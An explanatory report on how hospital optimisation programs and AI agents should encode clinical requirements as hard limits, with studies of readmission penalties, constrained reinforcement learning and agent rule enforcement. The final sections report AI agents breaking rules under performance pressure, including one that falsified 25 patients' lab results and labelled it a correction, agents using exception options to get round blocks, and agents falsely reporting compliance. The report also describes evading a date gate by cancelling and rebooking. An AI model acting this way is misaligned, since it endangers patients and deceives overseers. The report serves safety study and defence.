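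Those increases exceed the earlier trend by 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points. The study covered roughly 300,000 discharges a year, so an extra 0.25 points would mean nearly 800 more deaths a year. Pneumonia deaths also rose faster than before, while heart-attack deaths fell after the announcement. Most of the increase for heart failure and pneumonia came from patients who died without returning to the hospital. This could have happened because hospitals turned away patients who needed to come back, or because more dying patients chose to stay at home.

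Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, analyzed similar Medicare data by month and found no evidence that the program increased deaths. The death rate after discharge for heart-failure patients was rising by 0.004 percentage points a month before the program was announced, by 0.010 after the announcement and by 0.006 once the penalties began. Neither change in the trend was statistically significant, and a separate analysis suggested the rise had begun in 2007.

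These two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An extra 0.006 points a month for the 30 months between the announcement and the penalties would add 0.18 points, close to what Wadhera and colleagues reported. Khera and colleagues' data could not distinguish an increase of that size from chance. The starting date is also uncertain. CMS began publishing hospitals' readmission rates in 2009, according to MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018), so hospitals may have changed their practices before Congress acted.

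Counting only deaths after discharge can also make better care look worse. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 heart-failure patients, 43 die there and 71 of the other 957 die within 30 days of leaving. With better care, only 35 die in the hospital, but the eight extra survivors are very ill and four of them die within 30 days of going home. Total deaths fall from 114 to 110, while the death rate after discharge rises from 7.4% to 7.8%. Shorter stays can also raise this rate without adding deaths, because a patient who dies on the sixth day counts as a death after discharge if she went home on the fifth.

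Wadhera and colleagues also counted deaths within 45 days of admission, which avoids this problem. By that measure, deaths did not rise significantly for any of the three conditions after the penalties began. They concluded that more research was needed to establish whether the policy had caused the increase in deaths after discharge.

But better survival in the hospital can't be the whole explanation. Khera and colleagues found that the share of heart-failure patients who died in the hospital or within 30 days of leaving rose from 12.7% in 2006 to 13.6% in 2014. Those figures aren't adjusted for how ill the patients were, and the patients were getting sicker. Replying to an earlier study, MedPAC analysts argued that hospitals had stopped admitting easier cases, according to Cardiovascular Business' *New analysis*. The remaining patients would have a higher death rate even if their care was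 just as good. MedPAC found "no compelling evidence" that the policy had increased deaths, and estimated that it saved Medicare $2 billion a year, according to the American College of Cardiology's *MedPAC Report Calls For Expansion of Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018).

Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, better isolated the penalty's effect by comparing hospitals that were more likely to face it with hospitals that were less likely to. Nationwide changes in patients' health should matter less in this comparison. He found lower mortality after heart attacks and no meaningful effect for heart failure or pneumonia. But he also found that better care explained only about half of the fall in readmissions. The rest came from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted.

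Later data also make it less likely that the penalties had a large, lasting effect on heart-failure deaths. *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Vohra, Moghtaderi and colleagues, 2024) followed about 1.26 million people after their first hospital stay for heart failure. Deaths within 30 days of discharge rose from 6.7% in 2008 to 7.4% in 2013, then fell to 6.3% in 2018, although the penalties continued. Better treatment may have hidden some continuing harm, and the paper lists payment policy among the possible reasons for the earlier rise. The penalties probably did not cause a large increase in heart-failure deaths, but a small one remains possible.

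### What happens to the target when staff neglect a patient?

Hospitals found shortcuts under both policies. In England, they admitted patients to meet the time limit, which cost money but usually gave the patient a bed and a specialist. In the United States, they saved money by avoiding admitting some patients who came back, which could leave a sick patient at home.

The four-hour target also discouraged neglect, because a hospital that ignored a patient in the emergency department would miss the target for her. But under the readmissions penalty, a hospital could avoid a readmission by doing nothing for a patient who returned.

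The same check works for software objectives:

| Objective | What happens if staff neglect the patient | Important outcome it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scheduling cost | The cost can fall if she gives up and stops booking | Her health while she waits for an appointment |
| Shorter emergency stays | The average can improve if she leaves early and nobody counts her visit | Whether a serious illness went unnoticed |
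| Meeting the four-hour limit | The hospital does worse once she passes four hours | Whether the decision about her care was right |
| Fewer readmissions | The hospital does better if it turns her away | Death or worsening illness at home |
| Shorter hospital stays | The average falls if she goes home too soon | Whether she can manage at home |

An objective can be unsafe even if neglecting a patient does not improve its score. For example, a doctor can meet the four-hour limit by sending home someone with an undiagnosed stroke. An objective whose score does improve when staff neglect a patient needs separate protection, especially if an agent is pursuing it and can book the patient's ambulance home itself.

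### Where evidence about AI is missing

None of the studies of scheduling and triage software described here shows that the software injured or killed anyone. Samorani and colleagues measured waiting times, and Levin and colleagues analyzed speed and money. The Chicago hospital noticed the problem with its length-of-stay model before the model could misdirect case managers. The readmissions studies show what could go wrong with software that predicts or plans discharges, but they evaluated a payment policy, not an algorithm.

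This is weak evidence of safety, because the harm can easily be missing from a hospital's own figures. If a patient goes home too early and dies there three days later, the hospital's figures show a short stay and no readmission. Someone has to link the hospital's records to death records to detect the death.

Even with linked records, a small increase in deaths is hard to detect. Suppose 7% of heart-failure patients normally die within 30 days of discharge, and a new discharge program raises this to 7.25%, about the size of the disputed increase linked to the readmissions penalty. By the usual statistical standards, a randomized trial would need about 166,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single hospital treats that many, so it could use a harmful program for years without seeing the effect in its death rate. Hospitals that use the same product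 would have to pool their records. Ideally, they would first introduce it in a random order so that they could compare similar patients with and without it.

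## How can a clinical requirement be written so that no saving outweighs it?

Suppose a program chooses tomorrow's staffing plan for an emergency department. The hospital has set a maximum wait for urgent patients and counts anyone who waits longer as late. Plan A brings in extra staff and costs $40,000, and no urgent patient is late. Plan B costs $31,000, and three are late. (These plans and the variations below are invented.) The program's choice depends on how the hospital writes the requirement.

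### A price on lateness or a limit on it

The hospital can put a price on each late patient. This price is a penalty weight, w, and the program picks the plan with the lowest total of:

cost + w × L

Suppose an agent picks the plan with the lowest total of cost + wL, where L is the number of urgent patients seen late and w is the dollar penalty for each one. Plan A costs $40,000 and no urgent patients are seen late, so its total is $40,000. Plan B costs $31,000 but three are seen late, so its total is $31,000 + 3w. The agent therefore picks plan B whenever w is below $3,000.

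With a weight of $5,000 per late patient, the program picks plan A only at today's prices. If agency nurses become scarce and plan A's cost rises to $50,000, plan B saves $19,000, or $6,333 per late patient, and the program switches to plan B even though nobody at the hospital has decided that lateness matters less. WISeR's quality adjustment has the same weakness, since a reviewing company can earn back the penalty with more denials.

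Alternatively, the hospital can set a limit, d:

minimize cost, subject to L ≤ d

With a limit of zero, the program can't choose plan B even if plan B is free. It compares costs only among the plans that meet the limit.

A penalty of $1 million per late patient would also lead the program to choose plan A, but large enough savings could still outweigh it. If a year-long plan saved $3 million and made two patients late, the savings would exceed the $2 million penalty. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against writing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because a program can violate them when other rewards are large enough.

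Hospital models still often use prices. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) describes a staffing model for intensive care that assigns separate costs to each nurse, each missing nurse and each surplus nurse. If a missing nurse costs less than an extra shift, the model leaves the gap. The researchers measure how bad the worst shortages are only when they evaluate the finished schedule.

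*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compares a drug-dosing policy trained only to reduce pain with a "safety-aware" one trained to reduce both pain and deaths, with deaths weighted ten times as heavily. If a death and the worst possible pain throughout a stay each count as 1 before weighting, removing all of that pain would justify raising a patient's risk of death by up to ten percentage points. Doctors accept some risk to relieve pain, but few would express the trade-off this way.

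For purely mathematical reasons, weights can also rule out a plan that would be chosen under a limit. Suppose a plan C costs $38,000 and makes one patient late. It beats plan A only if the weight is below $2,000 and plan B only if the weight is above $3,500, so it would never be chosen under any weight, but it would be chosen under a limit of one late patient.

Fixed weights can exclude realistic options too. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) examined 11 simulated ways to run an emergency department, each trading shorter waits against longer opening hours for a minor injuries unit. None of the 11 was worse than another on both measures, but four of them could not be chosen with any fixed weight. A manager who asked for the fewest opening hours that kept the average wait below a limit could get any of the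 11 by changing the limit.

### What a limit costs

Algorithms often enforce a limit by turning it into a price that adjusts itself. They minimize:

cost + λ × (L − d)

The Lagrange multiplier, written λ (lambda), works like a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts as it runs. The algorithm raises λ while the plan breaks the limit and lowers it when the plan is well within the limit. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of this method.

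With a limit of zero late patients, λ starts at zero and the program picks plan B. Plan B's three late patients push λ up until it passes $3,000, and the program switches to plan A. If plan A's cost rises to $50,000, λ rises past $6,333 and the program still switches to plan A.

Once the algorithm settles, λ can also show the shadow price, which is what the hospital would save by loosening the limit by one unit. Suppose the hospital can change plans from day to day, and the limit applies to the daily average. Allowing an average of one late patient a day would let it use plan B every third day, which would cut the average cost from $40,000 to $37,000. The shadow price is therefore $3,000 per late patient.

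If the limit applies to each day separately, loosening it to one or two late patients saves nothing, because neither plan has one or two late patients. Loosening it to three saves $9,000.

Managers can learn from the shadow price without letting the program act on it. If preventing one late patient costs $50, nobody needs to discuss the limit. If it costs $50,000, the hospital should look for a cheaper way to see urgent patients on time, or ask whether the limit is stricter than necessary.

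### When every plan breaks the limit

On a surge day, a bus crash fills the department and every plan makes at least two urgent patients late. Plans D and E each make two late, at costs of $58,000 and $52,000, while plan F costs $35,000 and makes six late. No plan meets a limit of zero late patients, so the problem is infeasible. The program may stop without an answer, or it may fall back on a penalty weight that a developer added for such cases. With a weight of $4,000 per late patient, it would then pick plan F, even though that plan makes four more urgent patients late than D or E.

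Lexicographic ordering avoids this. The program ranks plans by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties:

1. Find L*, the lowest number of late patients that any plan achieves.
2. Among the plans with L = L*, pick the cheapest.

Here L* is two, so the program picks plan E. The program should also raise an alarm, because people can do things that it can't, such as calling in off-duty doctors or postponing planned operations. If the alarm goes off every Monday, the department has too few staff on Mondays and should stop treating them as surge days.

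Skalse and colleagues point out that, unlike a fixed limit, this method doesn't require anyone to know in advance how much safety is achievable. They also prove that their algorithms converge on the right ordering, provided, among other conditions, that the system repeatedly tries every action in every situation. The algorithms don't guarantee safety while the system is learning, so a hospital would have to train it in a simulation.

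Once a patient is late, making her wait another three hours doesn't change the number of late patients, so a program that minimizes that number first and the cost second will delay her further if that saves money. The hospital can fix this by adding a criterion between the two, the total number of minutes that patients wait beyond the limit.

Minutes can cause the opposite problem if the program puts them first and counts all of them. It would then pay any sum to shorten a five-minute wait to four. A thresholded version minimizes only the excess over the limit, and then the cost:

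first minimize the sum of max(wait − limit, 0), then minimize cost

On an ordinary day the excess is zero for every plan that meets the limit, so the program picks the cheapest of them. This version is harder to learn by trial and error. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the few earlier methods for lexicographic tasks lacked guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This difficulty doesn't arise for a day's staffing plan, because a program can compare all the options directly.

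### Limits on a risk

So far the program has known exactly how many patients each plan would make late. In practice it has forecasts, and operations overrun and ambulances arrive in clusters. A chance constraint limits the probability of harm:

P(L > 0) ≤ ε

If ε is 5%, the program can use plan A when the plan has a 3% chance of making anyone late, but not when it has an 8% chance.

Caserta, García Romero and Vaquero (2026), in *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling*, apply this idea to operating rooms. For each operation they reserve the average duration plus a buffer:

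buffer = σ × √((1 − α) / α)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the duration, a measure of how much it varies, and α is the highest acceptable chance of an overrun. If σ is 30 minutes, a 10% chance requires a buffer of 90 minutes, a 5% chance requires 131 minutes and a 1% chance requires 298 minutes. A zero chance would require an infinite buffer. The formula gives a larger buffer than most operations need, because it holds for any pattern of durations with the same average and standard deviation.

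The risks also add up over a day. If each of ten operations has a 2% chance of overrunning, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 20%.

Caserta and colleagues compared three ways to control this daily risk in a simulated week of 50 operations. Two use a weighted reward for reliability, and the table shows their results at the highest weight tested. The risks are upper limits on the chance that at least one operation overruns its reserved time. The cost is idle time plus overtime in minutes, with overtime counted more heavily.

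| What the program does | Risk on the worst day | Risk on the best day | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards average reliability | 33% | 12% | 5,801 |
| Rewards the worst day's reliability | 26% | 26% | 5,185 |
| Keeps every day below a fixed limit | 36% | 36% | 2,373 |

When the program was rewarded for the average, it made Friday very safe, because Friday had the fewest operations and safety cost little there. It left Wednesday, the busiest day, with nearly three times the risk. The fixed limit treated every day alike and cost less than half as much, but at a higher risk. The researchers set that limit at the lowest level the schedule could meet, so it reflects the capacity of the operating rooms and may differ from the risk a surgeon would accept.

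### Why limits on averages fail

A staffing plan is a single decision, but an agent makes a chain of them. If it gives the last bed to one patient now, it may have none for a sicker patient tonight. Researchers model such chains as Markov decision processes, in which each action changes the situation partly by chance and the next decision starts from there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit:

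minimize E[total cost], subject to E[total harm] ≤ d

E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this standard form and warns that harm can still exceed the limit in some runs.

If the expected number of late patients can't exceed one a day, the cheapest policy is to use plan B on a third of days, for example by rolling a die each morning. Three patients wait too long on each of those days. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a similar example, in which an agent earns one point and does one unit of damage each time it repeats an action. If the expected damage can't exceed five units, the best policy is to repeat the action with a probability of five in six each time. About one run in six then does no damage, and about one in six does ten units or more.

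Good days can also cancel out bad ones. If the limit is one late patient a day and the department alternates between none and two, its net excess after 100 days is zero. Counting only the days above the limit gives an excess of 50 patients. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that this count can keep growing while the net excess is zero. Its guarantees cover the total over many rounds of learning and don't make each round safe.

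Stricter versions exist. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies the limit at every step, so a low figure at one step can't make up for a high one at another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a form in which total harm must stay below the limit with a probability of one:

P(total harm ≤ d) = 1

The same problem arises among patients on a single day. Suppose 19 patients wait 50 minutes each and one waits 240. The average is 59.5 minutes, which meets a 60-minute limit although one person waited four hours.

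Limits on the average wait for each group of patients catch some of these cases. If the woman who waited four hours is one of five patients who need an interpreter, and the other four waited 50 minutes each, the group's average is 88 minutes and breaks the limit. If she is instead one of 19 patients who don't need an interpreter, and the other 18 waited 50 minutes each, the group's average is exactly 60 minutes and meets the limit.

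A limit on each patient's wait catches any wait that is too long, but it can miss unfairness between groups. If ten patients from one neighborhood wait 10 minutes each and ten from another wait 58, all of them are within a one-hour limit. Samorani and colleagues found a disparity of this kind in appointment scheduling.

| Limit | One patient in 20 waits 240 minutes, the rest 50 | One group waits 10 minutes, the other 58 |
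|---|---|---|
| Average wait of 60 minutes | Met | Met |
| Average wait of 60 minutes in each group | Depends on her group | Met |
| Gap of 15 minutes between group averages | Depends on her group | Broken |
| 60 minutes for each patient | Broken | Met |

A limit on the expected wait is weaker than any of these, because it averages over days as well as patients. If the average wait is 40 minutes on nine days and 200 minutes on the tenth, the overall average is only 56 minutes. A hospital therefore needs a limit for each patient to prevent dangerous waits, and a limit on the gap between groups to prevent unfair ones. Averages are still useful for budgets and overtime, where a cheap day makes up for an expensive one.

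### Which requirements can be hard?

A hospital can write a requirement so that no saving outweighs it if the hospital controls whether the requirement is met and the program can check this before acting. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints, which a program can check with a formula, from implicit ones, whose violations it must first learn to recognize. A minimum number of nurses on a shift is an explicit constraint, while a rule against discharging patients who will get worse at home is implicit and depends on the program's estimate, which can be wrong.

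| Requirement | Can it be hard? | What to do when it can't be met |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician examines everyone who comes to the emergency department before anyone sends them away | Yes, because the hospital controls it | The patient stays until someone has examined her |
| A ward never has fewer than a set number of nurses | Yes, when planning a shift | If a nurse calls in sick, raise an alarm and stop new admissions to the ward |
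| No patient waits longer than the maximum for her level of urgency | Yes, on ordinary days | Minimize the number of late patients, then the minutes, then the cost, and raise an alarm |
| No patient dies | No | Set hard limits on the care that prevents deaths, and monitor deaths separately |

A limit of zero deaths would be infeasible because some patients die whatever a hospital does. The program would raise an alarm each morning until staff ignored it. If the limit covered only deaths in the hospital, the program could get closer to meeting it by turning away the sickest patients or sending dying ones home.

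Scheduling models already treat some clinical rules as requirements that no saving can outweigh. In *Evaluating Bio-Inspired Metaheuristics for Dynamic Surgical Scheduling* (2026), a simulated operating room must be cleaned between patients, however long the queue is. A patient also can't leave the operating room until there is space in recovery, so a full recovery room stops surgery.

The wording of a hard constraint matters as much as the numerical limit. An agent that can edit triage levels could meet a limit on urgent patients' waits by classifying fewer patients as urgent, so a nurse should set the level and the agent should have no way to change it. A patient who leaves before seeing a doctor should count as late. The agent must also obey the limit, which requires separate checks on its actions.

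### Who should set the numbers?

The clinicians who treat the patients can best judge when a wait becomes dangerous, and patients should have a say in which harms count. The hospital's board should approve the limits after seeing what they cost, since it has to find the money. Neither the vendor nor a manager whose bonus depends on the savings should set them. Zhao recommends recording who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules must never be broken.

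According to Boresta and colleagues, people often choose weights informally and then treat them as fixed. Zhao suggests testing any weights that remain by changing them slightly and running the program again. If the resulting policy is very different, the hospital hasn't yet decided on its priorities.

A language model may be an unreliable source for the numbers, because its choices can depend on the order of the options. Boresta and colleagues asked AI agents to choose between pairs of emergency department plans from the perspective of a patient, a physician or an operations manager. They used two sizes of Qwen3.5 and showed each pair in both orders. The larger model's agents picked whichever plan came first in 69% to 82% of the test comparisons, whereas a consistent agent would have done so in 50%. The smaller model did worse. In 6 of 30 comparisons, it chose a plan with both longer waits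 and longer opening hours, and each time the better plan was listed second.

In a separate experiment on clinic appointments, the AI agents began with different priorities that matched their roles. After three rounds of discussion, most of those differences had disappeared or reversed. A hospital that used such a panel could mistake this for a consensus between patients and staff. The models were small enough to run on the researchers' own computers. Stronger ones may be more consistent, but the hospital would still not have consulted any patients.

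### The objection to absolute priority

Hard limits can waste resources that would help other patients more. Plan A costs $9,000 a day more than plan B, or about $3.3 million a year. If the three late patients each wait five minutes too long and come to no harm, the hospital could do far more good by spending that money on home visits for people with heart failure. Absolute priority can do damage even when money isn't the constraint, because doctors who rush to see every urgent patient within the limit have less time for those at level 3, some of whom turn out to be seriously ill.

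In Caserta and colleagues' simulated week of surgery, a moderate weight on the worst day's reliability gave a 46% risk on that day. Lowering that risk to 26% nearly tripled the operating cost and raised planned overtime from 39 minutes to 1,764. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar trade-off in public health policy, where constraints that are too cautious rule out beneficial policies and loose ones risk harm.

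This objection is right about small risks. A hospital shouldn't give absolute priority to shortening waits that are already safe, and penalty weights suit such trade-offs. It should keep hard limits for serious harms and set each one at the point where the danger begins. It should also give level 3 patients a separate limit, so that the program can't protect one group by neglecting another. Clinicians should decide in advance which limit comes first if they conflict.

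A limit still implies a price, because a board that keeps a limit with a shadow price of $3,000 has accepted that preventing one late patient is worth at least $3,000. But people make that trade once for everyone, and they can explain it or change it, whereas a program with a penalty weight makes it again for every patient, whenever the saving is large enough. With a limit, the program can't let any saving outweigh the requirement, although the board can still decide that the requirement costs too much.

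### What hospital studies have found

Researchers have tested several of these methods on hospital problems, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. The results below come from simulations and past records, not from use on patients.

*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) used intensive care records to train policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers counted how often each policy broke rules based on treatment guidelines, such as by giving high doses of drugs that raise blood pressure before giving enough fluid. They then retrained the policies with a 10% limit on the average share of decisions that broke a rule.

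| Policy | Decisions that broke a rule | Estimated value of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Simpler model, no limit | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| Simpler model, with limit | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Fuller model, no limit | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Fuller model, with limit | 5.3% | 0.662 |

The limit more than halved the violations and reduced the estimated value by less than 3%. But it limited only an average, and even the best policy broke a rule in about one decision in 19. The values are estimates of what would have happened if doctors had acted differently, and Zhao warns that a policy can score well on past records without improving care.

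*Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (Zhang, Hadfi and Ito, 2026) uses data from about 60,000 admissions to simulate a hospital in which each department has its own agent. The agents decide how many patients to accept and can speed up discharges by at most 15%. Medically unacceptable transfers are ruled out by a hard constraint, a filter that removes them before an agent chooses an action, whereas discharging patients too early only carries a penalty.

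That penalty was small. The researchers' formula deducted about 0.52 points from an agent for the fastest discharge setting and one point for each patient in the queue. Apart from staffing costs, an agent therefore scored higher if rushing discharges removed a single patient from the queue.

Over 4,000 simulated hours, delays totaled 2,081 hours with the agents and 117,478 hours in a hospital that never adjusted its plans. In a separate test, delays were 3,109 hours without the filter and 2,835 with it, but results varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. The share of patients who left intensive care too early was 0.19% without the filter and 0.21% with it. The researchers say the filter preserves clinical safety, but these figures don't show that it does. The researchers also compare the simulated rates with 2.6% in real hospital records, although simulated patients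 can't have the complications that make real discharges go wrong.

The Madrid test by Caserta and colleagues is closer to practice. They took surgery records from 2016 to 2018 at HLA Moncloa, a private hospital, planned ten schedules using only the information available beforehand, and then tested them against the actual durations. Compared with schedules based on average durations alone, their method cut delays of more than 90 minutes from 3.0 per schedule to 0.1, and overtime from 597 minutes to 347.

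The hospital's planners already add informal buffers, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. Much of the improvement also came from simply setting a risk limit. Giving every operation the same 10% limit on its chance of overrunning resulted in only 0.2 long delays per schedule and 392 minutes of overtime. Choosing a separate limit for each operation improved on that only modestly, so a hospital could get most of the benefit from a uniform limit, which its planners can understand and check.

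Limits on how long individual patients wait are rarer. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty* (2025) trains agents to choose the next operation as emergencies arrive during the day. It leaves limits on the longest waits for non-elective patients and on the chance of finishing late to future work.

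## How are these requirements enforced on an agent that plans and acts?

A hospital can tell an agent about a limit, or it can block changes that would break the limit. It can tell the agent by writing the limit into the instructions of the language model that runs it, for example "Never move an urgent visit past its limit." To block changes, an engineer puts a separate program between the agent and the appointment book. When the agent proposes a change, the program looks up the patient's limit and rejects the change if the new date is too late.

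Instructions are a weaker safeguard than a separate program that checks the agent's actions, because nothing in a language model enforces them. The model reads the rule as text, along with the task, the patient's messages and anything else it has looked up, and then produces the action that its training makes likely. The rule lowers the chance of a violation, but a pressing task can raise that chance again. The separate program applies the same test whatever the model has concluded.

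The booking software often won't catch the mistake either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested agents on simulated airline bookings, where the software carried out any properly completed request, even if airline policy forbade it. For an agent running on a small model, 78% of failures left the database wrong without an error message. In one task, a customer lied to get a cancellation that the policy ruled out. Agents handled this correctly in at most one of 16 attempts without an outside check, and in all 16 with a check that read the booking itself.

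### How often do agents break written rules?

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 40 simulated jobs, 19 of them in healthcare and drug research. The instructions give the agent a role and its rules, and the task adds a performance target that conflicts with those rules. In one job, hospital leaders want a patient-safety score of at least 98 to avoid an outside audit. Each job has one version that states the target and another that orders the agent to meet it. A panel of AI models judged whether the agent had intentionally broken a rule to reach the target.

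| Model | All runs | Target stated | Target ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 28.8% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 22.5% | 35.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 35.9% | 30.8% | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
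| Qwen3.6 27B | 43.8% | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

In one run, MiniMax M2.7 had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database met the laboratory cutoff. It overwrote the other 25 patients' results and labeled the change a data quality correction.

When the researchers later asked each model to judge its own violations, seven of the 11 models that had committed any rated at least 82% of them unethical. Newer versions were not reliably safer. The violation rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. The test jobs were designed to tempt an agent, some with deliberate loopholes, so violations should be far less common in ordinary hospital work. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations, but its true rate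 on such jobs could still be as high as about 9%.

In a newer test, where an agent found a rule strongly affected whether it broke the rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks at seven invented organizations, including a regional health system. The agent couldn't finish any of these tasks without breaking a rule, and it had no way to contact anyone who could lift the rule, so the right choice was to stop and report. In some runs, the agent also received an instruction at the start to finish the task and up to six automatic reminders. The table gives the average share of runs with a violation.

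| Where the agent found the rule | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| The user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

When the agents were under pressure and the rule was in a document, violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The agents had rarely missed the rule, since in 98% of these violations it had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. Most hospital rules are in policy documents, so copying the important ones into the agent's instructions is an easy improvement, but a violation rate of 8.5% is still too high for a rule that protects patients.

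Stronger models also break procedural rules while achieving good results. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) turned 47 real patient-advocacy cases, such as getting a walker for someone with two insurers, into simulations. Across 14 models, agents achieved everything the patient needed in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 28% of those successful runs. Most often, they acted without a required permission, such as the patient's consent to share her records. Claude Opus 5 got the right outcome most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but followed all the rules in only 52.5%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 60.3% and 49.6%.

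When two of the models were given a permitted route to follow, their share of fully correct runs rose, from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. Agents may therefore break fewer rules if a hospital spells out the proper procedure as well as what is prohibited.

### Five layers of enforcement

The simplest protection is to give the agent no means of taking forbidden actions. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system that starts with the fewest tool permissions a task needs and then checks each action against further rules. The trial-recruitment agent could falsify laboratory results only because it had permission to edit patient files. A scheduling agent needs to read a patient's urgency level but never to change it. It shouldn't have emergency overrides either. In a sample of violations that Lee and colleagues examined, the agent most often broke the rules by using an exception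 option after the normal route was blocked.

The next layer is a gate, a fixed rule that tests each proposed action before it takes effect. For the scheduler, the gate could be:

allow the move only if new date ≤ referral date + limit for her urgency level

If a woman with heart failure was referred on March 2 and must be seen within 14 days, the agent can move her visit from March 12 to March 15 but not to March 19. The gate has to read the dates and the urgency level from records that the agent can't edit. The gates in *NOMOS* (2026) similarly use facts from real tool results and from what the user wrote, not from the model's own claims.

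Gates can improve an agent's work as well as its safety. Four of them raised the small airline agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a newer model's from 61.2% to 71.6%. Nearly all of the small agent's gain came from one gate, which made 161 blocks, all correct. Another gate, for baggage, made 42 blocks, 40 of them wrong. A fixed rule is predictable, but, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out, that doesn't make it correct or complete. A hospital should test each gate on past cases before relying on it.

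Gates work less well when a rule depends on meaning. A program can compare two dates, but *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that even a rule against sending personal information needs a fallible judge to decide what counts as personal. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Six agents wrote simulated radiology records, with details such as whether anyone had told the treating doctor about a finding. Some files contained misleading information, such as an outside letter that named the wrong side of the body.

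| Protection | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, fixed rules and a second language model that checked each entry | 13.2% |

The improvement from fixed rules alone could be due to chance, but the rules did catch some dangerous mistakes. In one run, a scan had shown a blood clot in the lung that nobody had reported to the doctor. The agent added a finding from an earlier X-ray to the same summary, marked as "communicated in person". A gate blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to another examination. About two-thirds of all blocks were unnecessary, but they did not measurably reduce the agents' success, since an agent could revise each blocked entry twice.

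A gate also checks only one action at a time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, rates such monitors as the most practical option but says their guarantees cover only one step or a few. The scheduler could get around the gate above by canceling the March 12 visit and booking a "new" one for March 19. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the agent's whole plan against the rules before the agent acts, then using the approved plan to guide the agent when a gate blocks an action. In the paper's tests, agents broke none of the specified policies and completed 1.7 times as many tasks as they did with the best alternatives.

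When the agent can't find a permitted action, it should pass the case to a person. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) sorts each plan into one of four responses: allow it, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or send it back for revision. Blocking alone often leaves the task unfinished. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that two small models rarely recovered after a block, completing the task in at most 21% of cases and almost never in the harder ones. The extra checking also at least doubled the amount of text the models had to process. A hospital should therefore limit retries and then alert a particular nurse or doctor, with a deadline and a deputy, because an alert to a shared inbox can go unread all night. This doesn't ensure that the person will catch the agent's mistakes.

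Every layer can break, so the hospital also needs a safe default. Reddy and colleagues' gates let an action through if the gate itself crashed, to avoid false blocks. Sah and colleagues' system accepted the agent's last proposal after three failed attempts, so that the experiment could continue. Both choices make sense in research but would be dangerous in a hospital. The Charité system rejected any claim about a patient's status that no rule covered, which is safer for a medical record. But the default has to depend on the action, because a crashed gate that rejected everything could block an agent from flagging a patient who is getting worse.

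The last layer is a log, which should be written by the checking program rather than the agent. Lee and colleagues had an AI judge classify the agents' final reports after 178 violations. The judge found that the agent falsely reported following the rules in 60 cases and disclosed the violation in only 67. The log should also include rejected proposals. Ten rejections for one patient may mean that the agent is looking for a way around the limit, or that the clinic has no appointments left.

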